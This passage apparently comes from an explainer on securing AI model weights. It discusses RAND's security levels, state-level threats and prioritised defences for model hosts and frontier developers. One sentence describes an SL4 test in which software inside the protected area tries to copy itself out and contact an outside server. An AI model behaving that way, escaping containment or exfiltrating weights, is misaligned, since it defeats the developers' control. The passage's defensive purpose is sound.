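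The cost also depends on how a company uses the model. *Threat Model*, an unsigned description of the attackers that SL5 should withstand, predicts that SL5 will matter most when models do AI research inside the company and earn relatively little from outside customers. Cutting such a model off from the internet would lose the company much less income than cutting off a public chatbot.

Companies may also complete a checklist and neglect testing. RAND accepts that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a company from its particular weaknesses, and says its levels are not a compliance standard. Its SL4 also includes a direct test, in which software inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside server, and a team of people separately tries to get information out. If a company passes every audit but fails this test, completing a checklist won't fix the problem.

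The hardest objection to answer is that no design will reliably stop a top state's best effort. At the extremes, some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder such an operation. RAND itself doubts that off-the-shelf products can currently protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state.

But a state can mount only a few operations of that kind. RAND expects each leading institution to carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at the highest priority. Defenses that stop the standard operations would protect most developers most of the time, and a state would have to use one of its few highest-priority operations against the rest. These defenses would also stop criminals, who are more likely than states to publish or sell what they steal.

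### Where to start

A small host that runs public models for business customers mainly needs to protect their data and credentials. RAND advises companies at this level to rely on established security products and cloud services, because building their own tends to introduce flaws. A reasonable order is:

1. Require a login on every service, remove from the internet whatever customers don't need to reach, and give administrators hardware security keys.
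2. Replace shared, permanent credentials with narrow, temporary ones, and delete customer data as soon as the service no longer needs it.
3. Patch exposed software within days, or within hours if attackers are already using the flaw.
4. Run each customer's code in its own virtual machine and block outbound connections by default.
5. Store security logs under a separate account, and authorise whoever is on call to shut systems down.

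Confidential computing and strict limits on data volume can usually wait, unless the host also holds customers' private models.

A frontier developer needs all of this too, but its weights justify further measures:

1. Find every copy of the weights, delete the unnecessary ones, and move the rest to a few central stores that very few people can read directly.
2. Make sure that no single account, administrator or identity system controls the weights, the network limits and the logs.
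3. Limit outgoing data wherever weights are in use, including research clusters.
4. Test each layer on the assumption that the others have failed, and repeat the tests after every significant change.
5. Build isolated facilities, hardware limits on outgoing data, and vetted supply chains for the most capable models.

The last item will take the longest, possibly years, so planning for it should begin at the same time as work on the first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise companies to plan early for secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if they are not yet sure they will need them.
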